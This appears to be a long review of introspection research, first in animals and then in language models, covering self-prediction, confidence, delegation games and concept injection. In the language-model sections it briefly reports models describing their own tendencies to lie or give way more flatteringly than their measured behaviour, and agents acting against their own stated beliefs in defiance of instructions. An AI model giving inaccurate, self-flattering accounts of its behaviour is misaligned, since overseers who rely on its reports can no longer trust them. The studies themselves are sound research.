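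*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) distinguishes private ways of judging one's own knowledge, which rely on privileged access, from public ones. Searching your memory for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book is private, whereas judging from your qualifications that you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology is public, because a friend could do it equally well. Hampton lists three ways an animal could pass a test without private access.

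| How the animal could pass | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a cue in the task | It avoids pictures that have paid badly | Change the pictures or the task and see whether it still skips the right trials |
| It uses a cue in its own behaviour | It skips whenever it has been slow to respond | Make it decide before the test appears |
| Its responses compete | No answer attracts it strongly, so it drifts to the other option | Offer the option before or after the test, not alongside it |

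Natua could have passed in any of these ways. The middle one is especially plausible because he waggled his head and could have noticed that he was wavering. Comstock (2019) explains in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* that such an animal would be reading its body rather than its mind.

### Declining a memory test before seeing it

Hampton's own experiment with rhesus monkeys, from 2001, deals with several of these problems. A trial went as follows:

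1. The monkey saw a picture on a screen.
2. The picture disappeared and the monkey waited.
3. On some trials the monkey could either take a memory test or decline it for a less attractive food. On others it had to take the test.
4. In the test, it had to pick out the picture it had seen, and a right answer earned the better food.

The monkey chose whether to take the test before seeing it, so it could not have been reacting to its own hesitation over the answers. It declined more often after long delays, when it was more likely to have forgotten. It also declined far more often when Hampton had shown no picture, even though the delay was the same, so the delay was not its only cue. But an onlooker could have seen that no picture appeared, so the blank trials are weak evidence of private access.

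Better evidence comes from comparing tests that monkeys chose to take with tests they had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and then answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. On the rest it guesses among four pictures and is right 25 per cent of the time. When it has to take every test, its accuracy is:

(0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 67 per cent

Suppose a monkey has no memory for 40 per cent of tests and scores 67 per cent overall. If it declines exactly those tests, its accuracy on the rest rises to 95 per cent, whereas declining the same number at random leaves its accuracy at 67 per cent. Hampton's monkeys did well on the tests they chose even after long delays. Trials with the same delay look much the same to an observer, so something about the monkey's memory on each trial probably influenced its choice.

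*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* later extended this to a different kind of memory. Monkeys saw five pictures in a row and were then tested on which of two had come first. A right answer earned two food pellets, and declining the test, when allowed, earned one. The monkeys declined more often when the two pictures had been close together in the list, which made the test harder, and they were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

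*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) also describes an experiment that disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The monkey still declined at appropriate times, although nothing in the task itself had changed. Only one monkey took part, so the result needs repeating.

### Betting, committing and looking

Researchers can also measure an animal's confidence after it answers, by letting it bet on whether it was right. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine, only one of which had been among the six. After touching the picture it thought it had seen, the monkey chose between two bets. The high bet paid a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the low bet always paid a small reward. Monkeys bet high more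 often after right answers than after wrong ones. In another version, a monkey collected tokens that it could exchange for food, and lost some when it bet high on a wrong answer. Monkeys bet sensibly in this version too, whether they bet before or after the memory test.

Rats can learn to pass a version of the betting test, according to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*. Rats have no anterior prefrontal cortex, which is important for human metacognition, so if they monitor themselves, they probably do it differently from humans. Besides waiting longer for a reward, animals can show confidence by moving. Chimpanzees took a memory test on a computer and then had to walk to a dispenser in time to collect any food they had won. They set off before hearing the result more often when they had answered correctly.

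When an animal bets after answering, the two responses no longer compete, but the animal could have noticed how quickly it answered. Declining before the test removes that cue, so the two designs complement each other.

The simplest design needs little training. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view of an ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape can bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they have not seen where the food went. An ape might simply search until it sees food, but three findings make this unlikely:

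- Apes that can locate food by sound look less often when the experimenter shakes the baited tube and makes the food rattle.
- When looking takes more effort, apes cut back on looking that they don't need and keep up the looking that they do.
- When the food is better, they look more often even if they already know where it is.

The last result is evidence against competition between responses, because if responses were simply competing, a more tempting reward should make an ape grab sooner. But it doesn't show that the ape represents its own ignorance, since an ape that only weighed risks would also take more care when more was at stake.

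Free-living monkeys pass too. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports a tube experiment with results like those from captive macaques, which suggests that the behaviour does not come from long laboratory training. Capuchins, which are monkeys from the Americas, do less well. They look into transparent tubes unnecessarily, and into bent tubes that could never show them the food. When they sort boxes of dots, they readily learn to use a response for "intermediate" boxes but rarely use one for "uncertain", even when errors are penalised. This is evidence against the view that macaques treat "uncertain" as just a label for middling boxes, because capuchins could have used it that way too. But capuchins also tolerate risk well, and they choose "uncertain" more often when the rewards change, so they may be bolder rather than less aware of their uncertainty.

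### Two sceptical readings

Carruthers is also sceptical, but for a different reason from Le Pelley. He accepts that simple conditioning cannot explain all the results, but thinks that an animal with a weak memory may sense a risk, or feel anxious or curious, and act on that without representing its own mind. Similarly, a woman who feels nervous on a ladder may climb down because the ladder seems dangerous, without thinking about her nerves. The experiments that are hard to explain on one reading differ from those that are hard to explain on the other.

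| Result | Learning which cues pay badly | Risk, anxiety or curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| The dolphin skips tones near 2,100 Hz | Explains it | Explains it |
| Monkeys skip hard trials when feedback comes only after a whole set | Has difficulty, because they can't tell which response earned what | Explains it |
| Monkeys carry skipping over to new tasks | Has difficulty, because the old cues are gone | Explains it |
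| Monkeys do better on memory tests they choose than on those they have to take | Has difficulty if the trials look alike | Explains it if a weak memory causes the feeling |
| Apes look mainly when they have not seen the food hidden | Has difficulty with the effects of sound and effort | Explains it |
| Disrupting part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex makes its bets worse but not its answers | Leaves it unexplained | Could explain it if that area handles risk |

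Together, these results are good evidence that some monkeys and apes respond to more than their history of rewards. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020) go further in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys* and conclude that rhesus monkeys can introspect. Carruthers's reading is much harder to rule out, because it accepts that the animal's behaviour can depend on the state of its memory and denies only that the animal represents that state.

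Experiments on mistaken confidence narrow the possible explanations a little. Monkeys bet differently on high-contrast and low-contrast pictures, although the contrast did not affect their accuracy. Their bets must therefore depend on something other than how good their memories are. This could be a signal that represents memory strength but is sometimes wrong, or a feeling of safety that high-contrast pictures happen to produce.

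The dispute is partly about definitions. Kammerer and Frankish don't require introspection to involve concepts, so for them an uneasy feeling could represent a monkey's weak memory, just as a weight on the back could represent an animal's fear. Whether the feeling represents memory depends on what makes it vary. An experimenter could change the stakes while keeping the memory test equally hard, then change the difficulty while keeping the stakes the same. If the monkey's signs of unease varied with the stakes but not with its memory, Carruthers would be right about that feeling. If they varied with its memory at every level of stakes, it would be more natural to say that the feeling was about the memory.

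### Birds

Evidence from birds is less consistent. Pigeons have mostly failed the tests, or have passed in ways that simpler learning could explain. In two studies, crows, pigeons and bantam chickens could judge an answer after giving it but not before. They may have been judging by their own hesitation, which they could notice only after trying to answer.

Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, report more promising results from seven jays, each of which completed 88 trials. A jay watched an experimenter put its favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffle them, either with a single move or with three or four. It could then lift one red cup, or lift a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. After one move, all seven birds found the food more often than chance when they chose a red cup. After several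 moves they differed:

| | Chose the blue cup after several moves | Right when they chose red instead |
|---|---|---|
| Dolci, Jaylo and Poe | 71 to 75 per cent of trials | 80 to 83 per cent |
| The other four | 14 to 43 per cent of trials | 34 to 64 per cent, no better than chance |

The three successful birds could still have been following a rule such as "take the blue cup after several moves". Loconsole and colleagues argue that they were not just doing this, because they would then have been guessing when they chose red. But a jay that was good at tracking cups could take the blue cup on a random three-quarters of the hard trials, out of caution, and still be right 80 per cent of the time on the rest. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to remove the blue cup on some hard trials and see whether the bird did worse, but the blue cup was there on every test trial. The birds also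 chose red so rarely after several moves that Dolci's 83 per cent comes from about 12 trials. The experiment is good evidence that some jays avoid hard problems, but not yet that they know when they have lost track.

### Three kinds of self-report

Kammerer and Frankish assume that animals cannot report their mental states. In *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, Browning and Veit disagree and describe three kinds of report that animals might give.

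In symbolic direct reports, the animal uses a learned symbol to report a state. Trainers have taught some apes, parrots and dogs to use symbols for objects and apparently for some of their own desires. Researchers disagree about whether this is language, but an animal could report a state without having a language. These reports are usually single words, so they reveal little about how the animal represents the state. A dog that presses a button for "outside" may want to go out without representing that it wants to.

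Non-symbolic direct reports use a trained action. In the early 1990s, Carey and Fry trained pigs to show, by pressing a lever, whether they were in the anxious state that the drug pentylenetetrazole produces. The pigs later gave the same response without the drug when they met unfamiliar objects or expected an electric shock. An injection, a strange object and an approaching shock have little in common outwardly, so the pigs were probably responding to something inside themselves that all three produced.

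The pig may have been responding to anxiety, but it may also have been responding to a pounding heart or tense muscles. An experimenter could test this with a drug that raises a pig's heart rate without making it anxious. If the pig gave the anxious response, it was probably sensing its body. Even if it passed the test by not giving that response, its use of the lever would show only that it grouped the states together, not that it characterised them as anxiety, or as mental states at all.

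Indirect reports are choices from which an experimenter infers what the animal represents. Skipping, betting and looking are all of this kind.

Success on any single test can be explained in other ways, so Browning and Veit recommend combining independent tests that rest on different assumptions. The skipping, betting and looking tests have different weaknesses, and rhesus monkeys pass all three. It would be a coincidence if a different shortcut explained each success. But Subias and colleagues point out that animals may use different strategies in different tasks. They suggest making an animal switch between tasks within a session to see whether it applies one general strategy.

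### Which ways of life would repay introspection?

Browning and Veit also suggest starting from an animal's way of life, since evolution should favour introspection only where it helps survival or reproduction more than it hinders them. They propose using what Veit calls pathological complexity, a measure of the complexity of the trade-offs an animal faces over its life. Social animals might need different forms of introspection from solitary ones, and predators might need different forms from prey.

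Jays, for example, hide food and come back for it later. A jay that could tell whether it still remembered a hiding place could avoid wasted journeys. This is still conjecture, and Browning and Veit themselves warn against inventing stories about what would have been useful. But it can be tested, because if it is right, birds that store food should judge their own memories better than close relatives that don't.

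### Octopuses and other invertebrates

There is much less evidence about invertebrates. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes a mirror experiment with paper wasps. Wasps with a visible mark on the face touched the mirror more than wasps with an invisible one, but they did not groom the mark. They may have mistaken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp. Even passing the test would show only that a wasp recognised its own body, not that it represented its own mental states.

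In *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023), a commentary on Kammerer and Frankish, Mather looks for mental states in octopuses and cuttlefish in cases where they seem to weigh information before acting. An octopus bobs its head to judge distance, tends its wounds, and carries a coconut shell to shelter in later. A cuttlefish can wait for better food, and it shows false eyespots only to predators that hunt by sight. A male may imitate a female's skin pattern to deceive rivals.

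These are good examples of flexible behaviour, and some suggest planning, but an octopus can plan to use a shell without representing that it has a plan. Mather accepts that the examples indicate where introspection might be useful but reveal little about how it would work. A version of the tube task would be more informative. If an octopus went straight to the right jar when it had seen a crab go in, but checked several jars when it had not, researchers could run the same controls they use with apes.

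The number of minds in an octopus is also uncertain, because most of its neurons are in its arms rather than its central brain, and an arm can control some movements by itself. If an arm selects an object to grasp and sends a signal about this to the brain, the signal could be introspection or communication, depending on whether the arm and brain belong to the same mind, as with Aleph's query to one of its robots. The anatomy makes it reasonable to ask whether they do, but it does not show that an octopus introspects or that its arms have minds.

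### Describing a rhesus monkey

Researchers have tested rhesus monkeys more thoroughly than most other animals, so we can try to describe the monkeys' introspection on each dimension from earlier sections. In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments above addresses the question.

| Dimension | Known | Disputed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Choices vary with the state of its memory and the difficulty of what it sees | Whether it represents its uncertainty or is only uncertain | Whether it represents its desires or moods |
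| Directness | Bets do not normally depend on how fast it answered | How far it relies on other cues, such as contrast | How many steps lie between memory and bet |
| Format | Very little | Whether the output is a feeling or something more like a belief | Whether its parts can recombine |
| Flexibility | It uses the information in new tasks | How much new learning this takes | Whether training can change the monitoring itself |
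| Unity | Its judgments are more consistent within memory or perception than between them | Whether this means separate devices | Whether any devices correct one another |
| Reliability | It does better on tests it chooses, but contrast can mislead it | How much an onlooker could predict from the same cues | Accuracy about other kinds of state |
| Use | It skips tests, places bets and looks for information | Whether a sense of risk would do the same work | Whether it signals its confidence to other monkeys |

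The entry on directness comes from an experiment in which monkeys began to rely on their response times only after researchers disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex. They seem to normally have a better source of information and to fall back on their own behaviour when they lose it. Reliability also depends on timing. In one study, monkeys gained less accuracy from declining the test when they had to decide before seeing it, perhaps because they could not yet use how familiar the pictures in it felt.

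Hampton suggests three things a monkey might check when it decides whether to take a memory test. It might have a simple flag that indicates whether a memory is present, but not what it is of. It might call up an image of the picture and judge how vivid it is. Or it might try to recall the occasion when it saw the picture. All three would lead it to decline at about the same times, so we can't tell from the experiments on declining which one it uses.

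## Testing language models by what they say about themselves

Language models learn from text full of people's descriptions of themselves, so they could describe their own states fluently without having any access to them. For this reason, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, considers models almost uniquely unsuited to trustworthy self-report. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, add that the people who rate a model's answers during training may reward or discourage claims to have feelings, and that developers may instruct a model directly about what to say. Perez and Long see little reason to believe a model that outputs "I am in pain" or "I want a glass of water".

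Researchers have therefore turned to statements they can check. If a model predicts that it would answer "cat" to a question, they can ask the question and compare the answer. If it gives 80 per cent confidence for a set of answers, they can count how many are right. They can also test a model without asking it to describe itself, as in animal experiments, by recording which questions it skips when given the option.

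### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model that has studied them. One version of the experiment went as follows:

1. They recorded how Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, answered thousands of prompts, such as a list of animals to continue.
2. They trained Llama on questions about those answers, such as what the second letter of its next animal would be.
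3. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, on the same facts about Llama.
4. Both models then predicted Llama's answers to kinds of prompt that had not come up in this training.

Neither model could write out any reasoning first. The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just continue the list.

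| Model whose answers are the target | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so greater ability can't explain the advantage. Nor can a lack of training, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. But the models did need training to predict themselves well. Before it, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than if it had always given the most common answer.

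In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and trained it further on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed GPT-4o's answers, but the new training didn't include any questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

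Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might first compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". Similarly, a woman asked for the second letter of the first vegetable she would name could think of "carrot" and say "a".

Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model probably can't simulate writing a whole review in the computation it uses to produce one word. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on one kind of question with a short answer. Llama correctly predicted whether it would be swayed by a hint or by a user asking "Are you sure?" 74.5 per cent of the time, while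 GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5 per cent of the time.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model that simulates itself has privileged access, but they deny that this is enough for introspection in a strong sense. The model must also represent its own states, as Kammerer and Frankish's definition requires, and not just use them. A model uses its activations when it judges whether a review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. In the Mount Fuji example, the activations halfway through may likewise represent only a mountain, not the model's tendency to name it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also treats self-prediction as evidence that models draw on their own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of how they process information.

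### Whether the advantage comes from being the same model

Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o can just because Llama resembles itself more closely. A close copy of Llama would have the same advantage without access to the original's activations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models for an advantage in predicting themselves that resemblance could not explain. Some of the models differed only in their random starting weights.

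In one experiment, Song, Mahowald and Hu gave language models pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each sentence, and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. The researchers found no such advantage in this experiment or in a second one on predicting words. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were, but they matched its own no more closely than that similarity would predict.

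This is consistent with the results of Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-prediction before training. But their experiment compared Llama with GPT-4o, a very different model, so a close copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

Later work has trained models to predict themselves on a wider range of questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) shows that even strong models make simple mistakes about their own behaviour. In one example, a short misleading statement added to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would make no difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made three smaller open models better at predicting their own behaviour. But the trained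 models had no consistent advantage over other models at this task, and a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about broader tendencies, such as how often a model lies under pressure or gives up a right answer when a user objects. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They compared each model's measured behaviour across situations with several predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean a prediction put the situations in the right order, with the right relative spacing between them.

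| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
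| Nobody describes anything, and the researchers average other models' behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave predictions that were no more accurate than asking it about AI agents in general, but they were more flattering. Models that had seen only an outline predicted rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models were not detectably better than small models at describing themselves, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

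Blandfort and Pawar's explanation also fits the earlier success with single answers. A network computes a short answer in one pass, so training can connect a report to it, but no single pass represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. Similarly, a man who wants to know how often he interrupts others won't find out by attending to his current thoughts, and would do better to ask his colleagues. A frequency like this is hardly a current mental state, so a model could fail the test and still introspect by Kammerer and Frankish's definition.

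Some results are more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* tests frontier models on their own arbitrary preferences and reports that they have privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

### How sure a model is

A model's confidence in one answer is more like a current state than its long-run tendencies are. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish explicit confidence, which a model states in words, from implicit confidence, which researchers read from the probabilities the network gives to possible answers. Implicit confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than explicit confidence does. The network apparently contains information that its statements don't reflect, much as the children's gaze tracked their accuracy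 when their ratings did not. But researchers read these probabilities from outside the model, so even if implicit confidence tracks accuracy, that is not evidence that the model represents its own uncertainty.

Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated its chances of completing tasks, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Given their estimates, the models decided fairly rationally which tasks to attempt. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 2, a model that estimates its chance of success at 90 per cent expects to gain 0.7 points and accepts the task. If its real chance is 60 per cent, it loses 0.2 points on average.

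Working on a task doesn't necessarily correct a model's overconfidence. Several frontier models in the same study became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents were less well calibrated after seeing a proposed solution than before the work began.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence is about its own ability in particular. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If Claude says it can answer a question, Gemini says it can't, and each is judging its own ability, Claude should be more likely to answer correctly. After allowing for some models being better overall, they found that such differences in confidence did not predict which model would answer correctly. On factual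 questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard (similar evidence, in the terms of signal detection theory) and differed mainly in how readily they said yes (different criteria).

A model's confidence can track its accuracy fairly well without drawing on information that only the model has about itself. Most models fail obscure questions, so a model that recognises such questions and reports low confidence will appear to know its own limits.

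In mathematics, an apparent exception, confidence did predict which of two models would do better. The effect came from models trained to reason in writing, which had tried to solve the problem when the researchers asked whether they could. That is a sensible way to find out, but it does not show that a model can judge its ability without attempting the problem.

Researchers can also score confidence incorrectly. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) originally used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on open-ended factual questions. That ratio requires a choice between two options, which open-ended questions don't offer. Both numbers therefore came from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio was bound to be close to 1. A later version uses a different measure.

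### Passing a question on

In the Delegate Game, which Ackerman based on animal experiments, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is to maximise the team's score. The model first sees how often the teammate is right. If it has a usable signal of its own confidence, it should answer the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to the teammate.

Ackerman tested models released in 2024 and 2025. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, he found that many models still tended to delegate questions to a teammate if they had got them wrong in an earlier test. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3. Models were also influenced by misleading cues, and several delegated more questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated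 well enough for the team to score higher than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Hampton's monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, whereas these models saw the question first, so an unnoticed cue in its wording could explain what remains of the effect. Competition between possible answers is a less likely explanation, because models could still succeed when they only had to choose between answering and delegating, without giving an answer.

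A second game tests whether a model can work out what it would say. The model sees a question from an earlier test, but not the answer it gave. It is told that this answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. Because any change of wording can alter a model's answers, Ackerman also ran the game with a message that the previous answer had been lost. Many models switched answers more often when told the answer was wrong than when told it was lost, but even the best showed at most half of the increase that perfect self-knowledge would produce. He could rule out simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, on both sets of questions for only three models, all from OpenAI.

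Voudouris and colleagues gave the animals' opt-out task to vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, and to deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn from rewards. Each system had to tell apart two stimuli, whose similarity varied, and could decline to choose. They found limited evidence that uncertainty influenced when the systems declined. An agent that learns only from rewards is a useful comparison with a language model because it can't be copying human talk about doubt. But it is especially open to Le Pelley's objection to the dolphin experiment, because it may decline only when similar stimuli have brought little reward.

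A model can also have relevant information and not act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a task in which models lift cups one at a time to find a hidden object. The models were told to wait until the evidence identified the answer, but they often guessed even after writing that several cups remained possible. Rewarding them only for the outcome lowered their accuracy on average, while a method that also checked their stated beliefs taught them to act on those beliefs. These beliefs are about the cups rather than the models themselves, but a model could also report its own uncertainty accurately and then ignore it.

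### Training a model to introspect

In a commentary on Kammerer and Frankish's article, Robert Long argues that language models are not inherently incapable of introspection. They already model the world, including mental concepts, and have some abilities that resemble introspection, so deliberate training might develop the rest. Long places this possibility within Kammerer and Frankish's framework. The training questions would help determine a model's repertoire, and the result would be belief-like if the model could reason with it. Its directness would depend on what the model learned, since rewarding accurate answers could produce either a short route from state to report or a long inference.

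Perez and Long propose a way to do the training:

1. Limit text that would let the model copy human self-descriptions or look up facts about itself.
2. Train it on questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how accurate it is on a topic or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer.
3. Keep back whole categories of question and test whether it can answer those too.
4. If it can, ask about states that nobody can check directly, such as pain and desire.

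The main risk is that the model learns to answer accurately from outside evidence. It could estimate its score in mathematics from what it has read about similar models, and then answer questions about pain by imitating people. Perez and Long therefore suggest training a second version on matching questions that need no introspection, such as what the average score on a mathematics test is. If the first version reports having desires 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, the introspective training has made the report three times as likely. But it might have done so by making the model more likely to talk about itself, whatever states it has.

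Filtering the training text creates another problem, because a model trained on no text about feelings may not understand a question about them. The training could also change the states that researchers want to ask about.

Experiments so far give only limited support to the hope that training a model to answer some kinds of questions about itself will help it answer other kinds. *Looking Inward*, which Perez and Long co-wrote, found that training improved self-prediction but mostly failed to carry over to other tests of self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues found some transfer between types of question, but no consistent self-advantage. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before the training. All these studies adapted existing models instead of filtering the original training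 text, so none tested the full proposal.

### Could models introspect better than people?

In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may already introspect and could become more reliable at it than humans. They think models' processing power and skill at recognising patterns may give them a more sophisticated theory of mind than ours. They reject several objections, including that training data does not directly give models self-knowledge and that models deny having inner experience.

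*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* takes the problem with training data more seriously, suggesting that there may be no way to learn about one's own states from statistical patterns in text. The experiment in which GPT-4o predicted its changed answers is some evidence against this, because the model's training had not included those predictions. The experiment is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o could report a belief or a mood.

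If Gopnik or Carruthers is right about people, a better theory of mind could bring better self-knowledge, but it would also bring better knowledge of others. Where frontier models improved in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, they got better at predicting AI assistants in general, not at picking out their own tendencies. A model could become better than people at explaining behaviour, including its own, and still know no more about itself than an observer with the same theory. People also explain their own choices badly, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, so doing better than them may not be hard. To find out whether models do better, researchers would have to give people and models comparable tests, as Ackerman recommends for his second game.

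### Why the same score can have different causes

These tests can measure how reliable a model's self-reports are on a particular kind of question, and whether the model uses what it reports, but the scores alone don't show how direct the process is. Suppose three models delegate the same questions. One has a signal that tracks whether it has stored the answer. Another computes several possible answers and checks whether they agree. The third has learned which topics AI systems tend to get wrong. Testing them on new topics might distinguish the third model from the others, but the first two could still behave alike. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to examine the networks or change their activations, as they do in concept injection.

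Format is just as hard to infer, because a language model reports everything in words. The report "I am unsure" looks like a belief whether it comes from something like a feeling, a thought with separate parts, or a fixed response to one signal. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of the network's activity passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without any concept of an activation or an alteration. An experimenter could test whether a model draws new conclusions from such a report, for instance whether it rechecks a calculation that depended on the altered state. If it did, the model would be using the information in its reasoning, but the original signal could still be a simple one that it had learned to put into words.

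## Testing language models by changing their internal states

An experimenter who puts a state into a model herself knows what an accurate report of it would be. Nobody has a record like that for a patient's toothache or a monkey's unease. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses this idea to test Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic. Its author, Jack Lindsey, calls the technique concept injection. To test the concept of bread, for example, he would proceed as follows:

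1. He asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations in one layer just before it answers.
2. He subtracts the average activations for 100 other words, which removes whatever any such request would produce. The remaining list of numbers is the concept vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
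4. On injection trials, he multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations in the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. At a strength of 2, an activation of 0.5 becomes 0.9 if the matching number in the vector is 0.2.
5. A second model grades the answer. To succeed, the answer must be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought and name the right concept. It must not mention the concept before making the claim.

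The last condition matters because adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to output "bread". Once the word appears, the model could infer from its own text that something is influencing its output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the network at a strength of 2. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect anything. If the injection was too weak, Opus 4.1 usually denied detecting a thought. If it was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" said that vegetables were good for it. In one trial with "ocean", the model mentioned the ocean, saying it remained calm, even as it denied detecting a thought.

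Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Opus 4 performed about as well, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones were not consistently better. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of its 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. These models all predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

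### Thoughts, text and intentions

A model might confuse an injected concept with something it has read. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence while injecting an unrelated concept over its words. In some trials he asked what word the model was thinking about, and in others he asked it to copy the sentence. Every model did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But a model could answer the question about its thoughts by naming whatever concept it was inclined to mention. So the experiment shows that the injected concept and the text stay separate, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents the concept as its own thought.

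Another experiment resembles choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for instance "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the false answer, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting the right concept after the answer did not make the model more likely to accept the word.

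The timing suggests that the model consulted activations from before the answer, rather than rereading the sentence and working out afresh whether "bread" was a likely reply. The mistake is useful evidence because Lindsey caused it by changing the earlier activations without changing the text. It does not establish that the model represents an intention, since simply checking whether the answer matched the earlier activations would produce the same result.

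### A bias towards saying yes

Injecting a concept might just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept. When Lindsey invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 per cent.

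*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Its detection rates include claims of detection that name the wrong concept, and leave out incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection in the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
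| Correct naming in the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The false-alarm figures are based on few trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

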